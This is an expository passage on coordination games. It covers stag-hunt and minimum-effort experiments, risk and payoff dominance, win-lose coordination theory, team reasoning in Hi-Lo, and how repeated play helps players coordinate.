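3. Now everyone with an estimate above some slightly lower cutoff chooses Hare. A player just below that cutoff can repeat the argument, which pushes the cutoff down again. It keeps falling until it reaches 50, where Hare is no longer worth more than an even chance of 100.
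4. The same argument works from the other end. A player whose estimate is below 0 chooses Stag, and so does a player slightly above 0, who sees at least about an even chance that the partner will choose Stag. This continues up to 50.

The players therefore choose Hare when their estimates are above 50 and Stag when they are below. At s = 80 both choose Hare and get 80, although each is sure that both choosing Stag would pay more and knows that the other is sure of this too. They still choose Hare because each player's beliefs about the other's estimate, and about the other's view of their own, get less precise at every step. The cutoff of 50 is the point at which the risk-dominant outcome changes from Stag to Hare.

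This is a strong result for ideally rational players, but real players would need a lot of reasoning to reach it. Two estimates can differ by at most 2, so each round of the argument lowers the cutoff by less than 2, and getting from 100 to 80 takes more than ten rounds. If risk dominance predicts what people do, it is probably not because they reason this way.

### How often people choose Stag

In the main experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. In every game, both players got 90 if they both chose Stag and 60 if they both chose Hare. Only the payoffs after a mismatch varied between games. The table shows six of the games.

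| Payoff to Hare against Stag | Payoff to Stag against Hare | Confidence that Stag requires | Chose Stag in round 1 | Chose Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

The first round is the closest to a meeting between strangers. Across all 16 games, students chose Stag 61% of the time in that round. They chose it less often when it required more confidence that their partner would choose it too, with no sharp change at 50%. In the game where Stag required 80% confidence, 60% still chose it, slightly more than in the game where it required 47%. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicts these choices well. The confidence required for Stag predicts them better, though in this experiment it made little difference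 among the games where Hare was risk-dominant.

Risk dominance was a much better guide to what the students should have done. Given how often they chose Stag in the first round, the risk-dominant action earned more on average in 15 of the 16 games, and in the other the two actions earned almost the same. The students were less cautious than risk dominance implies, but enough of them were cautious that Stag earned less on average in most of the games where choosing it required more than 50% confidence that the partner would choose it too.

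Ordinary risk aversion does not seem to explain the caution. In another version of the experiment, a student's points became the percentage chance of winning $35. Every extra point raised that chance by the same amount, so a student who wanted the prize had no reason to accept fewer points on average for safety. Students behaved almost the same as before.

Students who played only one stag hunt per round chose Stag more often than students who played the same game among 16 others. In the game where Stag required 62% confidence, the gap was already significant in the first round. Games on the same screen also seemed to influence each other, because students chose Stag more often in the first round when the neighbouring games required less confidence for Stag. Even a player who knows the payoff table therefore cannot be sure how a stranger will respond to it, since the response depends partly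 on which other games the stranger has seen.

Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. By the eighth round, the share choosing Stag was high in the only two games where Stag was risk-dominant, and ranged from 0% to 90% across the other games. This range helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether people usually coordinate on the better outcome.

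Who the partner is can also affect whether people choose the safe action. Peryman and Kelsey (2020), in *Ambiguity when Playing Coordination Games Across Cultures*, gave a stag hunt to British and East Asian students at the University of Exeter and showed them what their partner looked like. British students chose the safer action more when the partner came from the other culture, while East Asian students showed no significant difference. In an earlier experiment that Kelsey and le Roux describe, students played against either a grandmother with no knowledge of strategy or a professor of game theory, and they treated the grandmother as less predictable.

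### When one cautious player is enough

A larger group makes Stag much riskier, because a single cautious member can spoil the result for everyone. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied this with the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns, in dollars,

0.20 × the lowest effort in the group − 0.10 × the player's own effort + 0.60.

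Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses effort 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses effort 1. Any effort level that all the players share is an equilibrium, since working harder than the others is wasted and working less lowers the minimum. Effort 1 is safe because it pays $0.70 whatever the others do, while effort 7 pays only $0.10 if anyone else chooses 1.

Suppose the others each independently choose either 7 or 1. Effort 7 is then better than effort 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50%. A player in a pair therefore needs to be more than 50% confident that their partner will choose 7, while a player in a group of 15 needs to be about 95% confident in each of the other 14.

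The first groups had 14 to 16 members, who learned the group's lowest effort after every round. Crawford (1991) recounts in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that their first choices were widely spread. People did not begin by playing safe, but within ten rounds 72% had reached the lowest possible effort. The players seemed to understand the rules. When van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7, the highest effort, could never lower a player's earnings, 84% chose it at once and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84% reached the lowest possible effort within five rounds.

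Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several such experiments. The table shows the lowest effort in each group by the fifth round, and how much confidence a player must have in each of the others to choose effort 7 under van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs.

| Players | Groups | Confidence needed in each other player | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
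|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 50% | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 71% | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 87% | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 91–92% | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | about 95% | 0% | 100% |

The pairs succeeded partly because they stayed together from round to round, so a player could choose a high effort in the hope that the partner would follow. When Van Huyck and colleagues changed the pairs every round, efforts showed no clear trend. These players did not fall to the lowest effort as the large groups did, but they did not reliably reach the highest either.

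Weber also found that large groups can do better if they start small and newcomers see the results of earlier rounds. All five groups that started with 12 members ended up with a minimum effort of 1. Weber then started with pairs and added a few members at a time until there were 12. Several of these groups kept a higher minimum, in some cases 7, when newcomers had seen the earlier results. When newcomers had not seen them, every group fell to 1. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the players could expect of each other.

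These experiments gave coordination failure a reputation for being common. In their survey of the experiments, *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) question whether that reputation is deserved. The minimum-effort game with a large group is a severe test. A player who chooses high effort is quite likely to get the worst result, because just one person out of fifteen can cause it.

### When only a mistake can hurt

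In a stag hunt, a partner who chooses Hare may be perfectly rational. Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty*, used a game in which the partner has no such excuse. It follows an example by the economist Robert Rosenthal, and in one version the payoffs in euros were:

| | B takes the worse action | B takes the better action |
|---|---|---|
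| A plays safe | 9.75, 3.00 | 9.75, 3.00 |
| A relies on B | 3.00, 4.75 | 10.00, 5.00 |

B never gains by taking the worse action. If A plays safe, B gets 3 euros either way, and if A relies on B, the better action pays B 0.25 more. So if A is sure that B wants the higher payoff, A should rely on B. The safe action protects A only if B makes a mistake, doesn't care about 0.25 euros or wants to hurt A. But A risks losing 6.75 euros to gain 0.25, and so needs to be more than 96% confident that B will take the better action.

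Hanaki and colleagues varied both players' stakes. In two of the four games, A earned 8.50 instead of 9.75 by playing safe, and 6.50 instead of 3 after relying on B and being let down, so A needed only 57% confidence that B would take the better action. In two of the games, B earned 1.50 more by taking the better action, rather than 0.25 more. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In a separate condition, A played against a computer and knew that it would always take the better action.

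| A's safe payoff | B's gain from the better action | Confidence A needs | Human Bs took the better action | As relied on a human | As relied on the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.75 | 0.25 | 96% | 81% | 49% | 77% |
| 9.75 | 1.50 | 96% | 92% | 45% | 69% |
| 8.50 | 0.25 | 57% | 81% | 73% | 77% |
| 8.50 | 1.50 | 57% | 94% | 74% | 87% |

The doubts about human partners were justified. In the first game, almost one in five B players took an action that could only cost them money, so relying on B earned A about 8.70 euros on average, one euro less than playing safe. Playing safe also earned more in the second game, by about 0.30 euros. It earned less in the other two games, but around a quarter of the choices there were still safe.

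The A players responded to changes in their own payoffs but hardly at all to changes in B's. Raising B's reward from 0.25 to 1.50 made the B players more reliable, yet the A players relied on them no more. This suggests that many A players were not working out what B would do. They may have reacted to how much they could lose, which would be closer to maximin than to predicting B's choice. They could not easily learn from experience how B behaved, because participants saw only their own payoff after each round, and an A player who chose the safe action got the same amount whatever B did.

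In the first game, people chose the safe action 51% of the time with a human partner and 23% of the time with the computer, so doubt about the partner accounts for a little over half of the safe choices made with a human. It accounts for much less in the third game, where the figures were 27% and 23% and the difference was not statistically significant. People who played safe with the computer gave up a certain gain, which was 1.50 euros in the third game but only 0.25 euros in the first, where they might not have thought it worth any effort.

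In the second and third games, Hanaki and colleagues also gave participants a 16-question test of reasoning with patterns. Against humans, high scorers relied on B in 5.8 rounds out of ten and low scorers in 5.0, which is not a significant difference. Against the computer, high scorers relied on it in 8.8 rounds and low scorers in only 5.4. High scorers largely stopped playing safe when they had no reason to doubt their partner, so doubt seems to have been their main reason for doing it. Low scorers made nearly the same choices in both conditions, so doubt was probably not their main reason. One possible explanation, from an eye-tracking study that Hanaki and colleagues cite, is that some players never look at the other player's payoffs.

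## How far does reasoning from the payoffs alone take two players?

Some players in these experiments may never have looked at their partner's payoffs. Suppose instead that two players study the whole payoff table and reason about it without mistakes, but share no customs and attach no meaning to the names of the options. In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) worked out how far such players can get when every outcome is either a win for everyone or a loss for everyone. Each player knows the rules and knows that all of them want to win.

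### Win-lose games and what it means to solve one

In a win-lose coordination game, each player has a set of options, and the rules list the combinations that win. Every player gets 1 for a winning combination and 0 for any other. The restaurant game is an example, with two winning combinations out of four.

A protocol picks out one or more options for each player in every such game, and a player who follows it may choose any of them. A protocol is structural if renaming the options or swapping the players makes no difference to which options it picks out, apart from their new names. So if two options can trade places without changing the game, a structural protocol allows both or neither. If it allows a player to go to Luigi's, it must also allow that player to go to Fabio's.

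A principle is a condition that a protocol can meet, such as "never choose an option that is certain to lose if another might win". It solves a game if the players are certain to win whenever each follows a structural protocol that meets the condition, even if their protocols differ.

Goranko and colleagues call a principle purely rational if every ideally rational player would follow it in every game. They start with principles that nobody would dispute and work up to stronger ones.

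### Sure losers, sure winners and three robbers

Two rules require no assumption about the partner. Whatever the partner does, a player should avoid an option that always loses and take one that always wins. Suppose A and B have two options each. If only one of the four combinations wins, each player has an option that can never win, and they win because both avoid it. If three of the four combinations win, each player has an option that wins against both of the partner's, so either of them can secure the win alone.

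If each player in the second game also has a third option that always loses, the option that used to guarantee a win no longer does, because the partner might pick the losing one. A player who believes that the partner avoids options that always lose can ignore this possibility and choose as before.

The player can also manage without that belief. An option is optimal if it wins whenever any of the player's other options would win, so taking it is never a mistake, whatever the partner does. The old sure winner is still optimal in the larger game.

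With more than two players, optimal options solve games that have no sure winners or sure losers. Goranko and colleagues give an example with three robbers borrowed from a Norwegian children's book. Casper, Jesper and Jonathan want to steal a cake from a bakery. They need a crowbar to break in at the front door or a lantern to go in through the dark basement, and either way they need a ladder to reach the cake. Casper has the crowbar, Jesper the ladder and Jonathan the lantern. A constable scatters them before they agree on a plan, so each has to choose an entrance alone.

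They succeed if Casper and Jesper both go to the front door, or if Jesper and Jonathan both go to the basement. Casper's crowbar is useful only at the front, so going there succeeds whenever going to the basement would. The basement is optimal for Jonathan for the same reason. Once these two are in place, Jesper can go to either entrance. The robbers get the cake without having to predict what the others will do.

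Optimal options help less in two-player games. They solve only the games that the players could already solve by ruling out each other's sure losers and then looking for a sure winner.

### Removing worse options round by round

A player with no optimal option may still have one that is better than another, meaning that it wins whenever the other does and in at least one more case. Game theorists say that the better option weakly dominates the other. In the next game, each player has three options, which are lettered only for the reader. The players cannot use the letters.

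| | B plays a | B plays b | B plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays a | win | lose | lose |
| A plays b | win | win | lose |
| A plays c | lose | win | win |

Lines drawn between every two options that win together form a single path through all six options, with A's b and B's b in the middle. A's b is better than A's a, because both win with B's a, but only b wins with B's b. B's b is better than B's c in the same way. So A drops a and B drops c. This doesn't yet guarantee a win, since A might still play c while B plays a.

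But suppose each player expects the other to have made this cut. A's b now wins against both of B's remaining options, while A's c wins against only one. B's b likewise wins against both of A's, so they each choose b and win. On a longer path with n options each, the players need n − 1 rounds of elimination, and each round requires them to believe a little more about each other's reasoning.

The players also have to drop their worse options at the same time. Suppose A begins by dropping only A's own a. Both a and c are now worse than b for B, so A expects B to play b. Since A's b and c both win against B's b, A might settle for c. If B begins by dropping B's own c, similar reasoning could lead B to settle for a. If both happen, A plays c, B plays a and they lose. Goranko and colleagues therefore require every player to drop all their worse options at once in each round.

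### Avoiding options that have a double

The next game defeats all of these rules. It contains one unique pair and two identical blocks.

| | B: a | B: b | B: c | B: d | B: e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a | win | lose | lose | lose | lose |
| A: b | lose | win | win | lose | lose |
| A: c | lose | lose | lose | win | win |

No option here is better than another. But A's b and c differ only in name, so any reason for A to choose b is equally a reason to choose c. The same is true of B's b, c, d and e. If both players choose among these options, they may end up in different blocks, and if they pick at random they lose half the time. Neither player has another option equivalent to a, so players who see this both choose a and are certain to win. They have to ignore how many of the other player's options each choice wins with, because A's b wins with two of B's options and A's a with only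 one.

The game can also be symmetric between the players. Suppose A has an option that wins with either of two of B's options, B has one that wins with either of two of A's, and one separate pair of options wins together. If A has a reason to choose the option with two winning partners, B has the same reason to choose B's equivalent, and these two options lose when played together. The separate pair is again the only safe choice.

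This argument relies on both players reasoning alike. Goranko and colleagues compare it to "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's term for reasoning on the assumption that equally rational players will reach the same conclusion. Researchers who train learning agents use a related idea of symmetry to discourage private codes.

Players who look for symmetries still need the earlier rules. Goranko and colleagues give a game in which a player has an option that is sure to win, yet avoiding unsafe symmetries doesn't guarantee a win. They also prove that players can always follow both kinds of rule together, as long as they look for symmetries in the original game, before removing any options. Suppose the options form two separate pairs and the three-step path from before. Removing worse options reduces the path to its middle pair, leaving three separate pairs that look exactly alike. A player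 who considers only those pairs has no way to choose between them. But the middle pair is unlike anything else in the full game, so players who remember where it came from can both choose it.

### Games that nameless reasoning cannot solve

No structural principle can guarantee that players A and B meet when they must choose between two identical meeting places. A structural protocol has to allow A at least one of the places. Swapping the places doesn't change the game, so a protocol that allows one also allows the other. The same is true for B, so A could go to one place while B goes to the other. This could happen even if they had agreed on a protocol the day before, provided that they couldn't refer to the places by name.

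Two cars that meet on a narrow road face the same game, and so do the two people whose phone call has dropped.

The argument works for larger games too. Two options are look-alikes if renaming the options, or swapping players as well, can put one in the other's place without changing the game. A winning combination is unsafe if the players could lose by replacing their options in it with look-alikes of any option in the combination. Goranko and colleagues prove that if every winning combination is unsafe, no structural principle solves the game:

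1. Take any structural protocol and any combination that it allows the players to choose.
2. If the combination loses, the protocol doesn't guarantee a win.
3. If it wins, it is unsafe. A structural protocol that allows these options must allow their look-alikes as well, and some of those lose together. So again the protocol doesn't guarantee a win.

A single protocol can solve every other win-lose game. Roughly, each player writes the game as a string of zeros and ones for every possible ordering of the options and players, finds the numerically smallest string, and chooses the first safe winning combination in it. Because both players consider every ordering, it doesn't matter how the game looked when each of them received it.

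Nobody would arrive at this method by thinking about what is reasonable, so the players would have to agree on it in advance, even though it doesn't mention any particular game or any names. Goranko and colleagues call an arbitrary rule of this kind a structural convention.

A guaranteed win is also a demanding standard. No structural principle solves a game with two identical meeting places and a third place where the players can never meet, so a player who cared only about guarantees would have no reason to avoid the third. As Goranko and colleagues acknowledge, players in an unsolvable game should still try to make a win as likely as possible. Two people who each toss a coin to choose between the real meeting places succeed half the time, and if they could try again, they could build on their first attempt.

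### Two sensible rules that clash

In some games that a structural convention can solve, it is hard to say what a rational player should do. The simplest example joins a single pair to a two-by-two block.

| | B: a | B: b | B: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a | win | lose | lose |
| A: b | lose | win | win |
| A: c | lose | win | win |

One sensible rule is to choose the option that wins with the most of the partner's options. This leads A to b or c, which each win with two options, while a wins with one. Another rule is to look for the simplest way to coordinate, which Goranko and colleagues liken to Occam's razor. This leads A to a, which belongs to the only pair of its kind. The players are certain to win if they both follow the same rule, and certain to lose if they follow different ones.

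Counting partners makes sense with someone who chooses at random, because b then wins two times in three. But a rational player who knows that the partner is also rational can't assume a random choice. Goranko and colleagues observe that common belief in rationality can therefore hurt the players. If each thought the other was irrational and would choose at random, both would choose from the block and win.

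The rule also fails badly in other games. If there are two identical two-by-two blocks beside the single pair, players who follow it choose from the blocks and may lose by picking different ones, though both could have won by choosing the pair. Goranko and colleagues would therefore use the rule only where the stronger principles don't apply.

The case for the unique pair is no better. A should choose it only if B is more than 50% likely to do so, and the same is true of the block. Choosing between the pair and the block is almost the same problem as choosing between the two restaurants. But the players can tell the pair and the block apart without names, so they could use a structural convention to coordinate. Goranko and colleagues conclude that at least one of the two rules isn't purely rational, and that arguably neither is.

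### The border between reason and convention

Goranko and colleagues found no clear line between reason and convention, though the extremes are easy to tell apart. Avoiding an option that cannot win is plainly rational. Choosing options whose number of winning partners is prime, another of their examples, could only be a convention.

They leave the ideally rational player undefined, so they cannot prove that such a player would follow any given principle. They can still exclude some principles, because if two can't both be followed in some game, at least one of them isn't purely rational. This test can also count against principles that seem well motivated. For example, it seems reasonable to avoid two-by-two blocks when there are two or more of them, and equally reasonable to avoid duplicated three-by-three blocks. But in a game made up of two blocks of each size, a player who followed both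 rules would have nothing left to choose. A more general rule about symmetry removes this conflict, but the example shows that a principle can look compelling until someone finds a game where it conflicts with another.

The strongest principle Goranko and colleagues are willing to propose combines repeatedly removing worse options with avoiding unsafe symmetries. They leave open whether a stronger principle exists, and whether this one would still hold if others were discovered.

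### Why best replies do not lead to High

Hi-Lo lies close to this border. Both players get 10 if they match on High, 1 if they match on Low and nothing otherwise. If they also got nothing for matching on Low, Low could never do better than High, and both players would drop it. With a payoff of 1, Low is the best reply to Low, so they can't rule it out this way.

Two players would solve the game if both followed the rule "choose the option with the higher payoff for matching", and people behave as if they do. In an experiment that Gold cites in *Team Reasoning*, 54 of 56 people chose High. The dispute is over whether rational players must follow such a rule or merely happen to share it. In *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, Bacharach (2006) found it ironic that game theory has no straightforward explanation for some of the simplest forms of coordination.

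Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, explain why rationality alone doesn't single out High. Even if it is common knowledge that both players maximize their expected payoff given their beliefs, each could still expect the other to choose Low. Saying that A should choose High "because both players prefer it" adds a premise that isn't in the theory.

Two players who both know that the other is rational cannot both believe that the other is equally likely to choose High or Low. A might argue for that belief on the grounds that A has no idea what B will do, and High would then be worth 5 and Low 0.5. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, consider this argument a fallacy. If it were valid, B could use it too and would certainly choose High, which contradicts the premise that B is equally likely to choose either.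 The contradiction doesn't make High a bad choice, since A does even better by choosing it if B is certain to choose it too.

As in the game with the block, players coordinate more easily when they have a lower opinion of each other's reasoning. Someone who thinks the partner picks at random chooses High, and so does someone who expects the partner to think that way. Such a cognitive hierarchy explains how ordinary people might succeed, but it requires at least one player to be wrong about the other.

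In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden gives a version of Hi-Lo with closer payoffs, which makes the problem harder to dismiss. A footballer, A, is about to pass to a teammate, B. If the ball and B both go left, the chance of scoring is 10%. If both go right, it is 11%, and otherwise it is zero. Passing right is better for A only if B is more than about 48% likely to go right.

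Sugden imagines that the day before, their coach told them both to go right because this gives the team its best chance. A agrees that right is best if B goes right, but objects that the coach's explanation gives B no better reason to go right than it gives A. A is asking "What should I do, given what B will do?", but the coach has answered the question "What should we do?"

### Payoff dominance as a rule of rationality

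John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dealt with the problem by adding to the definition of rationality the principle that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium when there is one. Under this principle, players choose High in Hi-Lo and Stag in the stag hunt.

The obvious objection is that the principle assumes what it was supposed to explain. According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi and Selten themselves regarded it as an unsatisfactory, temporary solution. It can also fail to predict what people do. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* describes a two-action game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half the participants chose the action that leads to it. Such a result need not refute a principle about ideally rational players, but a real player who relies on the principle may find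 that the other player has chosen differently.

Robert Aumann raised a different objection in 1990. If payoff dominance is a demand of reason, one might expect two players who agreed to choose the better equilibrium to keep their word, since neither would gain by breaking it alone. Aumann tested this idea on a version of the stag hunt:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

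Suppose A promises to choose Stag. Even if A plans to choose Hare, A wants B to choose Stag, because a player who chooses Hare gets 8 if the partner chooses Stag and only 7 if the partner chooses Hare. So A would make the same promise whether or not A meant to keep it, and B learns nothing from it. Stag is also risky, since it has the higher expected payoff only if the partner is more than 87.5% likely to choose it. Harsanyi found Aumann's argument convincing and abandoned the principle in 1995.

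The argument doesn't apply to Hi-Lo. A player who intended to choose Low would want the partner to choose Low too, and so would gain nothing by promising High. Promises are therefore believable, and payoff dominance could be a sound principle for Hi-Lo even if it isn't for the stag hunt. But this doesn't show why players who cannot exchange promises should expect each other to choose High.

### Gauthier's attempt to stay with individual reasoning

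The philosopher David Gauthier had proposed and defended nearly the same rule in 1975. He was replying to David Hodgson, who in 1967 had used a game like Hi-Lo to compare two kinds of utilitarian. Act-utilitarians each choose the action with the best consequences, given what others do. Rule-utilitarians follow the rule that would have the best consequences if everyone followed it. Hodgson argued that rule-utilitarians are sure to coordinate on the better outcome, while act-utilitarians have no decisive reason to choose it, even if they all want the same thing and know this about each other.

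Gauthier replied that this shows only that the act-utilitarian principle is incomplete. Its followers can add a Principle of Coordination, which requires each player to do their part in the equilibrium that payoff-dominates all the others, if there is one. The addition never contradicts the requirement to choose a best reply, because it only selects among equilibria. Gauthier also thought it was in the spirit of the original principle, since its purpose is still to make the consequences of actions as good as possible.

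Sugden objects that a principle can be consistent with individual rationality without following from it. To show this, Sugden uses an idea that game theorists sometimes appeal to, a book that contains a uniquely rational recommendation for every game. If all players accepted such a book, its recommendations would have to be equilibria, because otherwise someone would do better by ignoring it. But many different books would meet this condition. One could recommend High in Hi-Lo and another Low, and players who all trusted the same book would have no reason to disobey it. Gauthier's principle describes the book that most of us would prefer, but Gauthier doesn't show how a player who reasons only about their own best reply could discover that this book is the authoritative one.

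Gauthier also tried to extend the principle to games where the payoffs are equal. In an example set in 1910, A is travelling from Leicester to London and B has agreed to meet the train. Too late, they realize that two trains arrive at the same time, the Midland at St Pancras and the Great Central at Marylebone. Neither player cares which they use, so this is the restaurant game again. But both know that the Midland line is busier, which makes it stand out.

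Gauthier held that rational players cannot use this fact directly, because it makes no difference to the payoffs. They can instead redescribe their options as "seek the train that stands out" and "ignore what stands out", where ignoring it means picking a train at random. If a successful meeting is worth 5 to each, the table becomes:

| | B seeks | B ignores |
|---|---|---|
| A seeks | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
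| A ignores | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Now one equilibrium is better than the rest, and the Principle of Coordination leads both players to the Midland train. Sugden credits Gauthier with the important insight that a matching game can become a kind of Hi-Lo when the players describe it differently. But the new description doesn't come from the payoffs. The players must already agree on which train stands out, and the new table leaves out the option of deliberately meeting the Great Central train.

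### Team reasoning

Hodgson's contrast suggests another answer, in which the players replace A's question with the coach's. In team reasoning, a player asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and then does their own part. Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed this idea into a theory. Gold and Sugden write out its steps, which in Hi-Lo look like this from A's point of view:

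1. A is a member of the pair.
2. It is common knowledge in the pair that each of them identifies with it, meaning that each thinks of the pair as a single agent with a single aim.
3. It is common knowledge that each of them wants the pair's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that "both choose High" is the only combination that achieves this.
5. So A should choose High.

To reach this conclusion, A needs to know something about how B approaches the problem, but A doesn't have to assume beforehand that B will choose High. B's choice follows from the same steps.

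Caring about each other would not be enough. In Hi-Lo the players always get the same payoff, so a player who gives any weight to the partner's payoff still faces the same table. Gold and Sugden make a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose both get 8 if they cooperate and 6 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player 0. If each player now cares only about the pair's average, the payoffs are 8 for joint cooperation, 6 for joint defection and 5 for a mismatch. This is a variant of Hi-Lo, so the players still have to work out which equilibrium to aim for.

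The argument depends mostly on its second step, and supporters of team reasoning disagree about how a player comes to take it. For Bacharach it is a matter of psychology. A player either sees the game as a problem "for us" or doesn't, and Bacharach conjectured that games like Hi-Lo tend to prompt players to see it as one. Not every player has to see it that way, so let ω be the probability that any given player does. Team reasoners then look for the plan that is best for the pair on average, given that each player will carry out their part only with probability ω.

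In Hi-Lo, suppose pessimistically that everyone else chooses Low. If team reasoners plan to choose High, the pair get 10 when both are team reasoners, 1 when neither is, and nothing otherwise. Planning to choose Low gives a sure 1. High is the better plan if

10ω² + (1 − ω)² > 1, or ω > 2/11.

So team reasoners should choose High even if they expect only about one player in five to think as they do.

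Sugden treats team reasoning as something a person can choose to endorse, and requires assurance that the other player endorses it too. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force only once enough countries have ratified it. The requirement protects a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a lone cooperator can end up with nothing. But it is hard to satisfy when the players are strangers. Assurance might come from a public announcement or from long experience of how people behave, and two players who have neither would be waiting for evidence they can't get.

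### Does reason require players to think as a team?

Team reasoning shows that High is rational for players who already think of themselves as a pair. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a theory of rational choice should also say whether they ought to think that way. Gold and Colman doubt that it can, because reasoning about the best means to an end requires someone whose end it is. A has to judge the two ways of thinking by either A's own goals or the pair's, and choosing whose goals to use already takes a side. They think a moral argument for identifying with a group is more likely to succeed, but it would have to go beyond the kind of rationality that game theory deals with.

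Weirich (2007), in *Initiating Coordination*, rejects team reasoning and argues that individual reasoning can lead players to High. One objection is that team reasoning allows people to act against their own preferences, which is hard to defend as rational. This objection is serious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Hi-Lo the pair's preferences and the individual's are the same.

Weirich himself proposes that players first choose what to intend and then what to do. Forming an intention gives a player some reason to carry it out. If B can foresee that A intends to choose High, B's best reply is High, and A, knowing this, has a good reason to follow through. An intention to choose Low would work the same way but lead to a lower payoff, so a player choosing between the two intentions should prefer High. The proposal's weak point is how B could foresee A's intention when the two can't communicate.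 Weirich assumes that ideal players know enough about each other and doesn't try to explain how they learned it. With that knowledge, A is in much the same position as a player who moves first in full view of the partner, and Hi-Lo is easy for a player in that position.

One could also argue from the players' likeness, as in the games with symmetries between players. If B thinks exactly as A does, they will both choose High or both choose Low, and both choosing High is better. Gold and Colman report that most decision theorists reject this kind of reasoning because A's choice doesn't cause B's. The usual counterexample is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner chooses, however alike the players are. In Hi-Lo, neither option is better against both of the partner's choices, so a player loses nothing by following the argument if the partner does think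 the same way. But A still has to assume that B thinks the same way, which doesn't follow from B being rational.

In later work, Sugden gives up the claim that team reasoning singles out High. He allows players to reason as a team about any practice that gives everyone more than they could guarantee themselves alone. Gold and Colman point out that always matching on Low then qualifies. With the payoffs used here, it gives each player 1, slightly more than the 10/11 that a maximin player can secure. Sugden's later account fits populations that have settled into a mediocre convention, but it doesn't give strangers a unique answer.

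Even in its original form, team reasoning needs a single best combination. In the restaurant game, the pair would be equally happy at Luigi's and at Fabio's, so asking "What should we do?" gives A no more guidance than asking "What should I do?"

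## What changes when the players can try again?

If A and B can play the restaurant game more than once, they can use earlier rounds to help them coordinate. Suppose A goes to Luigi's on the first evening, B goes to Fabio's, and each learns where the other went. The payoffs are the same the next evening, but the restaurants are no longer quite alike, because A has been to one and B to the other.

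*Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) builds a theory of repeated coordination on this observation. As in the single-round theory, the players have no shared names for the options. Earlier rounds distinguish options that were identical at the start, and the players can use these precedents as focal points, first to match and then to keep matching.

### Why three options are easier than two

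With two restaurants, a first miss does not help. Each player can now tell "the place I chose" from "the place the other chose", but their positions are still symmetric. They miss again if both return to their first choice or if both switch, so they need exactly one of them to switch. If each switches with probability s, that happens with probability 2s(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1/2, where it equals one half. They can therefore do no better than toss a coin every evening. They need two rounds on average, and no number of rounds guarantees a match. After five rounds, one pair in 32 will still not have met.

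People who try to pass each other on a pavement, and keep stepping to the same side, are playing this game.

Now add a third restaurant. The players match in the first round with probability 1/3. If they miss, they have used two of the three places, and exactly one is left that neither has tried. Both can go there in the second round and be sure to meet. The average is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 rounds,

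which is less than with two restaurants, although the first attempt is more likely to fail. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, quote this strategy from Crawford and Haller's paper.

The strategy requires each player to know where the other went. With two options, both can infer this from a miss. With three, A knows only that B went to one of the other two places, and must learn which one to identify the unused place.

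The players must also be able to identify the options again. Goyal and Janssen illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. One player calls the options Top and Bottom. The other calls them Tottom and Bop, where "Tottom" means Top until a certain date and Bottom afterwards, and "Bop" means the reverse. If they match on Top just before that date and each then sticks to the "same" option, their choices no longer match after it, and each can accuse the other of having changed. Nobody speaks such a language, but the example shows that even "do the same again" works only if both players mean the same thing by it.

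### When can the players be sure of a match?

The trick with the unused option works for any odd number of options. In *Gradual Guaranteed Coordination in Repeated Win-Lose Coordination Games* (2020), Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm extend their earlier theory of win-lose games to players who try until they succeed. If the players always choose an option neither has tried, each miss uses up two options, until one is left. With five options they are certain to match by the third round, and with any odd number m by round m/2, rounded up. They can do this without agreeing beforehand if both follow the single-round game's principle of avoiding unsafe symmetries.

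No structural protocol can guarantee a match when the number of options is even. The options can then be divided into pairs of twins, and whenever A chooses an option, B might choose its twin. If this has happened in every round so far, swapping the players and swapping each option with its twin leaves the history unchanged. Any rule that allows A to choose an option next therefore also allows B to choose its twin, so the players can keep missing each other forever. This argument doesn't apply when the number of options is odd, because one option has no twin.

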